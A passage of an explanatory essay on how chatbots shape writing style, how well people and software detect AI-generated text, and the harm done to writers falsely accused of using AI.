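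An experiment by Yakura and colleagues supports the idea that chatbots directly influence people's word choice. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. People also copy one another's words in conversation, and a few minutes is a short test of a lasting habit. But the result shows that people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without noticing or intending to. Someone who writes "meticulous" may have learned the word from a chatbot, or from a colleague who did, and still have written the whole text themselves.

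### How many honest texts carry the style

In biomedical research, AI-assisted writing is now normal. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of open-access papers from December 2025 had signs of it. That figure includes papers whose authors used a model only to polish a single paragraph. It also depends on extending a trend from 2018–2022 three years forward, and people's own vocabulary may have changed since. But it fits a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and in 32% of Methods sections.

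AI use is so common in biomedical papers that signs of it are almost no evidence of fraud. They partly reflect where the authors live. For 2025 as a whole, AI use was estimated at 37% for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% for the rest, with 28% in Britain and 85% in South Korea. Before ChatGPT, authors in the second group used the marker words much less often than those in the first, but by 2025 they used them about equally often. Many of them were presumably using a model to write better English, a use that companies advertise.

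A writer who wants only light help may still end up with the model's style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that models revising essays replaced a much larger share of the original words than people did when revising their own. A tenant who asks a chatbot to tidy her letter about a leak may get back one that sounds much less like her.

The em dash has also become more common, though most papers still have none. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. About 4% contained an em dash through 2023, 8% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Sections such as the acknowledgements showed essentially no increase, so a change in the website's software is an unlikely cause. At the old rate, about a fifth of the 2025 papers with an em dash would have had one anyway. If AI assistance is anywhere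 near as common in preprints as in published papers, most AI-assisted Discussions contain no em dash.

Computer scientists who study language now use the style heavily. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" seven times as often in the field's 2026 papers as in those from 2019. Two experienced reviewers, who didn't know which year each example came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the older ones. But they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Both had co-written the study and expected to find the recent uses more annoying, which may have made them more sensitive to the phrase in general.

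The evidence from newspapers is harder to interpret. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran about 40,000 news and opinion articles from 2020 to 2024 through three detectors and counted an article as AI-generated if at least two flagged it. After ChatGPT came out, the share of opinion pieces flagged rose about tenfold in local papers and nearly ninefold in college papers, with the smallest rise at major outlets. Hardly anyone was generating opinion columns in 2020, so the earlier flags must have been mostly false alarms. The tenfold rise therefore started from a very low error rate, and the resulting share of articles could still be small. Some flagged items from radio and television stations were templated weather forecasts and subscription notices.

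*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-associated words have also become more common in news writing in languages other than English, though the change is smaller than in scientific English. It cites studies that found similar changes in political speeches and in the writing of companies and other organisations.

### "Delve" and formal African English

In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that he had noticed the word "delve" in an email someone sent him about a new project. He clearly took it as a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that "delve" was an ordinary word in the formal English they had learned at school, and that Graham was treating his own idea of natural English as everyone's.

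Graham's suspicion had some basis, since "delves" had become far more common in scientific abstracts. But those figures compare biomedical authors with their own earlier writing. If another group had always used the word ten times as often, and AI added the same number of uses to both groups' writing, old habit would account for one in 28 uses among the biomedical authors and more than one in four in the other group. Even if Graham's correspondent had used ChatGPT, the project would have been no less real.

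Some people went further and argued that Africans had taught ChatGPT the word. Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that month that AI companies had hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, who had passed on their formal English. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 favoured words in collections of different varieties of English and found no sign that any variety used them especially often. That is a weak test, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. "Delve" occurred about three times per million words in Anderson and colleagues' podcasts before 2022, so even a variety that used it twice as often would be hard to detect. Their 2025 experiment doesn't settle the question either, because nine in ten participants were from Africa and there was no comparison group from Britain or the United States.

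The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' made the broader case for writers like himself in a 2025 essay, *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me.* He traced his style to Kenyan schools, where exam compositions earned high marks for a rich vocabulary and balanced sentences, and ultimately to the formal English of British colonial rule. If "ChatGPT Writes Like Me" means that ChatGPT learned its style from Kenyans, the evidence is not strong enough to support it, but his defence doesn't depend on that claim. Kenyan pupils were writing this way decades before ChatGPT existed, so the style can't prove that a Kenyan writer used it.

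### From the "ChatGPT hyphen" to Nike

The rule that an em dash gives away AI is more recent. Crick (2026), in *Who will speak for the em dash?*, writes that recruiters and LinkedIn users were already discussing the idea in late 2024, and that the name "ChatGPT hyphen" came in March 2025, when someone commenting on a fast-fashion brand's post used it to complain about the dashes in the brand's advertising. A podcast clip then spread the phrase. The name was wrong, since a hyphen joins words and an em dash separates parts of a sentence.

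Many people defended the em dash, including newspaper columnists and a student editor who said her voice depended on it. Crick learned to distinguish the dashes as a computer scientist, because users of the typesetting program LaTeX type three hyphens for an em dash and two for the shorter en dash. He also found an online discussion of dashes from 2018 with more than 200 comments, none of which mentioned language models. Microsoft Word has automatically converted hyphens to dashes for decades, so some people use dashes without choosing to.

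British writers often prefer a short dash with spaces around it, while Americans generally use the em dash. Readers who treat the em dash as a sign of generated text are therefore likely to be more suspicious of an American who follows the standard conventions than of a British writer who does the same.

On 17 May 2026 Nike congratulated the tennis player Jannik Sinner in a post that ended, "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." Social media users accused the company of using AI. Drucker attributes the accusations to the dash, but the sentence also contains a "not just this but that" contrast, which advertisers were using long before ChatGPT. Drucker gives no evidence on whether a model wrote the post. Even if one did, the post appeared under Nike's own name, so nobody was misled about who was praising Sinner.

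## How accurately people and software spot generated text

The people who accused Nike judged one sentence by a rule about dashes. Detectors usually work on longer passages and combine many small clues. The best now make very few mistakes on ordinary English prose, but several that anyone can download flag most human writing as generated.

### How a detector reaches a score

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model and look up the probability the model gives to each word the writer chose. The usual summary is perplexity,

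exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of words or word fragments and *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*th one. If the model gave each of four words a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gave the last word only one chance in 50, the perplexity rises to about 4.5. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly pick likely words. Plain human writing on a familiar subject can have low perplexity too, which is the method's main weakness.

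According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", or how much the predictability of the words varies through the text. Binoculars, a free detector, compares probabilities from two language models.

Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on large numbers of human and generated texts to tell the two apart. The developers of Pangram, a commercial detector, also use "hard-negative mining": they find human texts that the program wrongly flags and train it again on those.

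A classifier can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained one on Kazakh text, and it almost always gave machine passages higher AI scores than human ones. But at its default setting, it wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. The machine passages in the training data were shorter on average, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat short length as a sign of AI.

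Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. A higher threshold protects human writers but lets more generated text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest first choosing a tolerable false positive rate, such as 0.5%, then setting each detector's threshold to meet it and comparing how much AI text the detectors still catch. The detection rate matters as much as the false positive rate, since one public detector in Ozaman's test flagged none of the human passages but also none of the machine-written ones.

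### Readers who guess and readers who know

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions like those on dating, job and home-rental sites were written by a person or generated by AI. The generated ones came from models that predated ChatGPT. In the main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as accurate as guessing. Paying them for correct answers hardly helped, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

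They still tended to agree with one another, because they shared the same mistaken ideas.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to suggest | What it really suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A human writer |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | A human writer |
| Family topics, "I" and "my" | A human writer | Neither |
| Repetition or nonsense | AI | AI |

A rule based only on repetition and nonsense would have been right 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues then picked generated profiles with the features readers associate with people. Participants judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written.

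These models are now obsolete, as are most of those tested in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's experiments, 2,340 people failed more than half the time to recognise election disinformation from nearly every model released since 2022.

Some readers spot generated text much better than others. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer first gave five freelancers 60 articles to judge. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience.

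On those 60 articles, the five experienced readers caught 92.7% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human-written ones. The other four readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones, though they were nearly as confident (4.0 on a five-point scale, against 4.4). The experienced readers then judged another 240 articles. Across all 300, the majority vote of the five was wrong about one generated article and right about all 150 human-written ones.

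The inexperienced readers made some of the same mistakes as Jakesch's participants. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, and they looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. When judging text from a newer model, they also looked for human habits, such as repeating "says" where a model would switch to "notes" or "explains".

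The vote of five experienced readers was more reliable than the readers were individually. One reader wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in one round, and another caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model. At two dollars per reader, the vote costs ten dollars an article. The 150 human articles are too few to establish a very low rate of false accusations, since a vote that wrongly accused 2% of authors would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of accusing none of the 150.

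Recent studies repeatedly find that ordinary readers can only guess whether a text is generated. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and gave human and generated ones almost the same scores. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but declined after about 30, as they increasingly called everything fake, which is worrying for anyone marking many essays.

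Professional knowledge doesn't seem to make up for a lack of experience with AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of generated academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones, which means they misjudged more than a third of the human writing. The review also covers 45 psychologists and psychotherapists who couldn't tell AI advice from experts' advice.

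### Second-language English and edited prose

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known case against detectors. It tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL English test, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

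The two groups differed in age and task as well as language, so that comparison alone can't show that language was the cause. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the wording of the same essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%. Perplexity changed as the explanation predicts, because a writer with a smaller vocabulary chooses more predictable words. A student could therefore use ChatGPT to make an essay less likely to be flagged by these detectors.

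Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, so their results are little evidence about the leading detectors of 2026. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin responded that its detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. The paper also raises the possibility that detectors misjudge autistic writers, though the evidence for this is so far only anecdotal.

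The direction of the bias can also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. A detector based on predictability would tend to flag the non-native speakers' essays less often.

The largest study of the problem, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), uses 135,389 pairs of documents from the editing company Wordvice, dating from 2018 to 2025. Each pair consists of a manuscript by a non-native English speaker and the same manuscript after a native speaker edited it. The content and author stayed the same, so any change in a detector's score came from the editing. Wordvice's rules let editors use AI to check grammar but not to rewrite.

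Park and colleagues ran 13 free detectors on all the pairs. These are some of the false positive rates for documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence.

| Detector | Method | Original manuscripts | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Predictability, using two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
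| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The same human edits made Fast-DetectGPT rate text as more likely to be AI-generated and MAGE rate it as less likely. The paper's tables give different sizes for these two shifts but the same directions. An author who pays an editor can't know whether the edits will raise or lower the rating without knowing which detector the journal uses. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

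The wide range in the first column can be explained by poorly chosen thresholds rather than bias. A detector that flags every document has a threshold that doesn't suit academic prose, and it might still distinguish texts usefully with a better one. The study also included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that non-native authors fare worse. One of its authors works for Wordvice, which sells the editing. The 13 detectors did not include Pangram or GPTZero.

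### The case for the best detectors

Researchers can be confident that people wrote a text if it predates ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 such passages, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. An old free classifier trained on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of them, depending on the genre. Pangram never flagged more than 0.8% in any genre, and GPTZero and Originality.ai, another commercial detector, never more than 2.4%. The researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using these same passages, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are, but Pangram also did well when they set thresholds in other ways.

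Four sets of results from 2026 versions of the software are at least as good. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 scholarly abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used 20,100 web pages from a control period when hardly any should have been machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 9,687 English texts from public collections.

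| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0, Originality.ai 19 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | Pangram 2 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | Pangram 0, Gemini 4 Carbon 1 |

A free detector flagged 1,593 of the same 20,100 web pages. The 2023 results used to argue that "AI detectors don't work" came from programs that differ from the best current ones by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

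These detectors also catch most generated text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each found 97% of the fully AI-written documents in the study by Desai and colleagues. Epoch AI's three detectors caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of the passages that imitated a particular author, and about a quarter of the scientific ones. Tools that rewrite generated text to disguise its origin can also lower detection rates sharply, though the effect varies by detector.

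The researchers simply asked Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, who had written each text. This hardly worked two years ago. In a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. Checking 1,000 documents costs about $27 with one of the newer OpenAI models and $376 with Pangram. One of the researchers works at Pangram, though the price comparison is unfavorable to the company.

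A general-purpose model can also explain its verdict with quotations, so an accused writer can respond. The explanations aren't always sound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a pre-2022 date in a text as proof that a human wrote it. On AI prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

Detectors may do somewhat worse in everyday use. Desai and colleagues left out non-English texts and web pages that might contain machine translation, so their human texts were unusually clean. Developers may have trained their detectors on some of the same public writing, although accuracy fell only slightly on stories too new to have been used in training. Epoch AI's writers were established authors, and Karr and colleagues didn't compare multilingual writers with others, so neither result shows whether Pangram and GPTZero are fair to people writing in a second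 language, such as a student rushing out a paragraph in imperfect English.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) offers stronger evidence on that point. It found very low false positive rates for both detectors on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT, when only the label "AI" counted as an accusation. When "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. An admissions office that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating therefore gives up much of the detector's accuracy.

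### Recent texts and partly generated ones

Once ChatGPT was available, a text's date no longer proved that a person had written it. Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%. The paper calls these flag rates rather than false positive rates, because some of the writers had probably used AI.

Most of the flags may well be correct. The results for the 306 older abstracts are consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged three or four of the newer abstracts, but it flagged about 50. Alternatively, people's own style may have moved towards the models', as it has in podcasts, so that some authors now write without AI in a way that detectors associate with it.

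The rates differed greatly by subject. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology ones. Karr and colleagues link the higher rates to longer, more academic words, and advise institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theologians' traditional style can't be the whole reason. Either theologians now use AI more in their abstracts than chemists do, or their own prose has changed.

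Karr and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash improve the wording of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues present this as a risk to honest authors, which it is wherever the rules allow such help. But they told the model to rewrite the prose, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A detector that flags the result has correctly identified a model's wording, though it can't determine whose research the abstract describes.

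Researchers don't agree on what should count as AI-generated text. In one of the collections that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words, but the benchmark labels the result AI prose. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that "LLM-generated text" has no consistent definition, and that a detector's result should therefore serve only as a reference. That now seems too pessimistic for text that a model wrote from start to finish, but it is still right for the tenant's letter about her leak, where any percentage depends on how somebody chose to count.

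Labels for individual sentences deserve even more caution. In a small trial described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1 labelled identical sentences differently when the text around them changed. It also rated a published article 93% human and labelled some passages as human even though the article credited them to ChatGPT.

### Arabic and Kazakh

Detectors that work in English can fail badly in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed et al., 2025) tested four commercial detectors on 100 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% as AI-generated, ZeroGPT 38%, Isgen 57% and Smodin 80%.

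The researchers also asked ten models to polish the articles lightly, changing about 10% of the text. Originality.ai had correctly passed 92% of the originals, but it passed only 12% of the versions polished by Mistral or by Google's Gemma 3. Both models had changed more than they were asked to. Judging by how many words the two versions shared, Gemma had replaced well over a third of the vocabulary and Mistral about a fifth. Claude Sonnet 4 had replaced about 6%, and Originality.ai still passed 90% of its versions. The amount of rewriting isn't the only cause, since a Llama model changed about as much as Mistral and 71% of its versions passed. Each model's score is also the same for 10% and 25% polishing, which suggests an error in the data.

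Ozaman's Kazakh results are worse, though the detectors were free ones trained on English. On human passages from before ChatGPT, the five programs had false positive rates from 0% to 81.4%, and one flagged 79.6% of student reports and essays. The worst program rated human passages as more machine-like than generated ones. Only 33 of 52 randomly checked human texts were complete and natural Kazakh, but the same program flagged 28 of those 33 as well.

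Pangram and GPTZero don't list Kazakh among their languages, so a university in Kazakhstan may be tempted to use whatever detector it can download. Ozaman built a better detector, which wrongly flags 0.9% of human passages. It catches 85% of text from the models it was trained on, but only 61% from two models made for Kazakh. Ozaman acknowledges choosing its final design after seeing the test results, which probably makes these figures a little too good.

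Even a strong commercial detector works less well outside English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of machine-written text in other languages, about twice as much as a free alternative.

### Naming the writer from one text

Desai and colleagues then asked models exactly who had written a text, without web access, a list of suspects or other samples. For generated text, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company almost every time for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 35% of the time for models from eight other companies. It nearly always mistook text from one Chinese model, Kimi K3, for Claude's. An investigator who used this method on propaganda could blame the wrong company's product, especially since some operators prefer models they can download.

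To test whether Fable 5.2 could identify human writers, the researchers used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and behind 69% of those by very active users. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

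The models can identify writers whose work was probably in their training data. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, and of none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. In principle, this could help clear a famous columnist accused of using AI, but not an unknown student. It has also taken away much of the protection of people who write honestly under a pseudonym, such as a reviewer criticising a powerful colleague.

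### What a flag is worth

As in the earlier example of the 1,000 letters, the value of a flag depends on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of AI texts that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*bt*/(*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose an organisation checks 10,000 texts with a detector that catches 95% of AI text, whether deceptive or honest, and wrongly flags 1% of human text. In one case, 1,000 of the texts are AI-written and 10 of those are deceptive. In a second case, 100 are AI-written and one of those is deceptive.

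| | 1,000 AI texts | 100 AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 | 99 |
| All flags | 1,040 | 194 |
| Share of flags on human texts | 9% | 51% |
| Deceptive texts flagged | About 10 | About 1 |

When fewer of the texts are AI-generated, about half of the detector's flags are false, even though it is just as accurate as before. Ozaman made the same calculation for Kazakh and found that if 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of one free detector's flags and 97% of another's would be false.

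A false positive rate of one in 10,000, which the best detectors seem to approach on clean English text, nearly solves this problem. With 100 AI texts, the detector would flag 95 of them and about one human text. But it would barely help the organisation find deceivers. With 1,000 AI texts, it would flag about 950, and some 940 of their authors would have deceived nobody. Even a perfect detector would do no better, because it can only identify AI text, not deception. To find the ten deceivers, the organisation needs other evidence, such as a prompt leak or an author who doesn't exist.

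Small error rates also add up for people who often have their writing checked. At a 1% error rate, a student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are random. If the detector reacts to something in some students' writing style, the errors will instead fall repeatedly on those few students.

A second detector may repeat the first one's mistake. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and did so independently, both would flag only one human text in 10,000. But the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested all wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have been expected to agree on at most about three.

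## What happens to writers who are wrongly suspected

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years, sent a prospective client a sample for a book proposal. The client emailed back that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw answered that she had written it all herself. She considered the job minor and let the matter drop, and the client hired somebody else.

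NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) gives both women's accounts. McGraw believes she lost the work because of the detectors. The client confirmed that she had screened the sample, but said she chose the other writer for experience and fit.

The published evidence that McGraw wrote the sample is her own word and her long career. The detectors' agreement is not strong evidence against her, because different detectors often make the same mistakes. NPR does not name the detectors, which matters because a flag from one of the best programs would be hard to dismiss, while flags from many free ones would mean almost nothing.

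The science blogger Janelle Shane had not been accused, but she has much better proof that she wrote her own work. In late 2022 she tested excerpts from a book she had published in 2019, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model, which would explain such a result. This can't explain McGraw's flags, because her sample was unpublished.

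### A student who sued

Orion Newby's case left a fuller record because he took his university to court. Newby, who has autism, started at Adelphi University in New York in August 2024, on a support programme for students with autism and related conditions. That November he handed in a history essay he had worked on with one of the programme's tutors. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero. Turnitin's detector had scored it as 100% AI-generated, and Oelze thought it didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. According to *Adelphi student sues university over allegations he used AI to write essay* (Roth, 2025), the university considered the paper "too advanced" for a first-year student.

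The university ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion, Newsday reports. Newby appealed, and two days later the official who had found against him rejected the appeal. His family then spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

In January 2026 a state judge, Randy Sue Marber, annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). She objected that the official had not considered results from two other detectors that both rated the essay human-written. The university had also denied Newby the chance to consult an adviser, which its own code promised, and had let one person decide both the case and the appeal. Marber also relied on an email in which Oelze told Newby he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision.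 She thought it undermined the accusation, though it reads more like surprise at the procedure than a change of mind about the essay.

Marber did not decide who wrote the essay, so CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstates the ruling when it reports that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat. Newby has consistently denied doing so, and a tutor's help could explain why the essay seemed unlike his other work. The two favourable detector results add little, because a detector that misses a lot of generated text will also pass a generated essay. Oelze says Newby admitted to him that he had used Grammarly, a writing program with AI features, but Newby says he told Oelze that a tutor had helped with his grammar. Newby's innocence is plausible but unproven, and there is much stronger evidence that the procedure was unfair.

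Marber also did not have to decide whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. American federal judges weigh expert evidence partly by whether researchers have tested the method, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. A university can discipline a student on much weaker evidence. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, argues that current detectors may fall short of the federal courts' standard.

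### A novel that its agents could not authenticate

In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, won a two-book deal with Minotaur, part of Macmillan. Fourteen publishers had bid for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and reports put the deal at between $2 million and $4 million. Then, according to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), an editor accused him of using AI to write parts of the novel, and his agents withdrew it.

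The agents said they could no longer establish how the manuscript had developed, but did not say that a model had written it. According to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), they said Falade had assured them he used no AI in writing or editing, and that parts of his story later changed. Falade says nobody asked him about AI. He has told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used it for research but not for writing. This may be the change the agents meant, but they have not said so.

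Falade says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). These could be good evidence if an independent person examined them, but so far the public has only his description. Plagiarism Today points out that the agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000, which they were unlikely to do without serious doubts, though they could have had such doubts about an honest book. American copyright law does not protect AI-generated text, so a publisher that pays millions for a novel needs more assurance than "probably human". Plagiarism Today thinks it "possible, even likely" that Falade is telling the truth. He may be, but the public evidence gives little basis for calling it likely.

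Falade, who is Black, also believes his race partly explains the scrutiny. Nobody has published the editor's reasons or any detector results, so outsiders can't check whether he is right.

Other novelists have since tried to assemble the same kind of proof. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped her, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research for her novel *Wild Horse Country*. The Quebec writer Thélyson Orélien's bestselling novel dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, in October 2026 over allegations of AI use and plagiarism. He then stopped compiling evidence that he had written it himself, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). Orélien denies using AI but has admitted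 to plagiarism in the past, The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026) reports. That admission makes his denial harder to trust, but past plagiarism is not evidence that he used AI.

### Book reviewers who blame AI

Readers also accuse writers in public without any investigation. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied how often this happens in Amazon reviews. In February and March 2026, he collected 863 reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted scores of 5 or more as accusations. He checked 50 reviews himself without seeing the scores and agreed with the model on 49.

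| Category | Critical reviews | Reviews counted as accusations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

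The two self-help reviews turned out not to mention AI authorship, which leaves 36 real accusations. The high rate for generative AI comes from only three books. The sample was chosen to favour harsh and prominent reviews, so the share of all readers who suspect AI is probably much lower than 4.4%.

Of the 36 reviewers, eight mainly cited the style of the prose, seven cited shallow content and seven gave no evidence. Only seven relied mainly on more concrete evidence, such as visible AI images or an author who did not seem to exist.

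Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. In ambient suspicion, a single reviewer uses "AI-generated" as a general complaint about dull or formulaic writing. In corroborated suspicion, several reviewers accuse the same book and point to specific evidence. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and for four of these at least one reviewer cited evidence of how the book was made. Two were gardening titles with apparently invented authors or AI-generated pictures. Corroborated suspicion is the better guide, but Amazon shows the most popular reviews first, so a later reviewer may be repeating an earlier one.

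Two of the ambient accusations are certainly false, because they concern books published years before ChatGPT. One reviewer wrote in 2024 that a 2018 book was mostly "either AI generated" or otherwise poor, and another complained in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT.

Dibia's figures also allow a rough estimate of how common such mistakes are. Of the 863 reviews, 223 are of books published before 2023, and two of those (0.9%) made these mistaken accusations. For newer books, reviewers made 34 accusations in 640 reviews, or 5.3%. If they accused newer books without cause at the same 0.9% rate, about six of the 34 accusations would be false. The real number could well be higher, because some reviews of the older books were written before ChatGPT was released and so could not have blamed it.

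A book's subject affects how readers explain its faults. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, self-help or gardening. Books about AI may contain more generated text, so prejudice may not explain the whole gap. In computer security, all the accusations were about guides to one company's certification exams. These guides are formulaic because they follow a published list of topics. One reviewer thought such a guide was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

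The accused books ranked no lower on Amazon's bestseller lists than the others. This offers authors only limited reassurance, because the study included only bestsellers and would have left out any book whose sales had been ruined by suspicion.

### Calling opponents bots

In political arguments, people often dismiss opponents by calling them bots. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) examines about 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". A language model trained on 2,000 hand-labelled examples identified more than 9 million of them as accusations.

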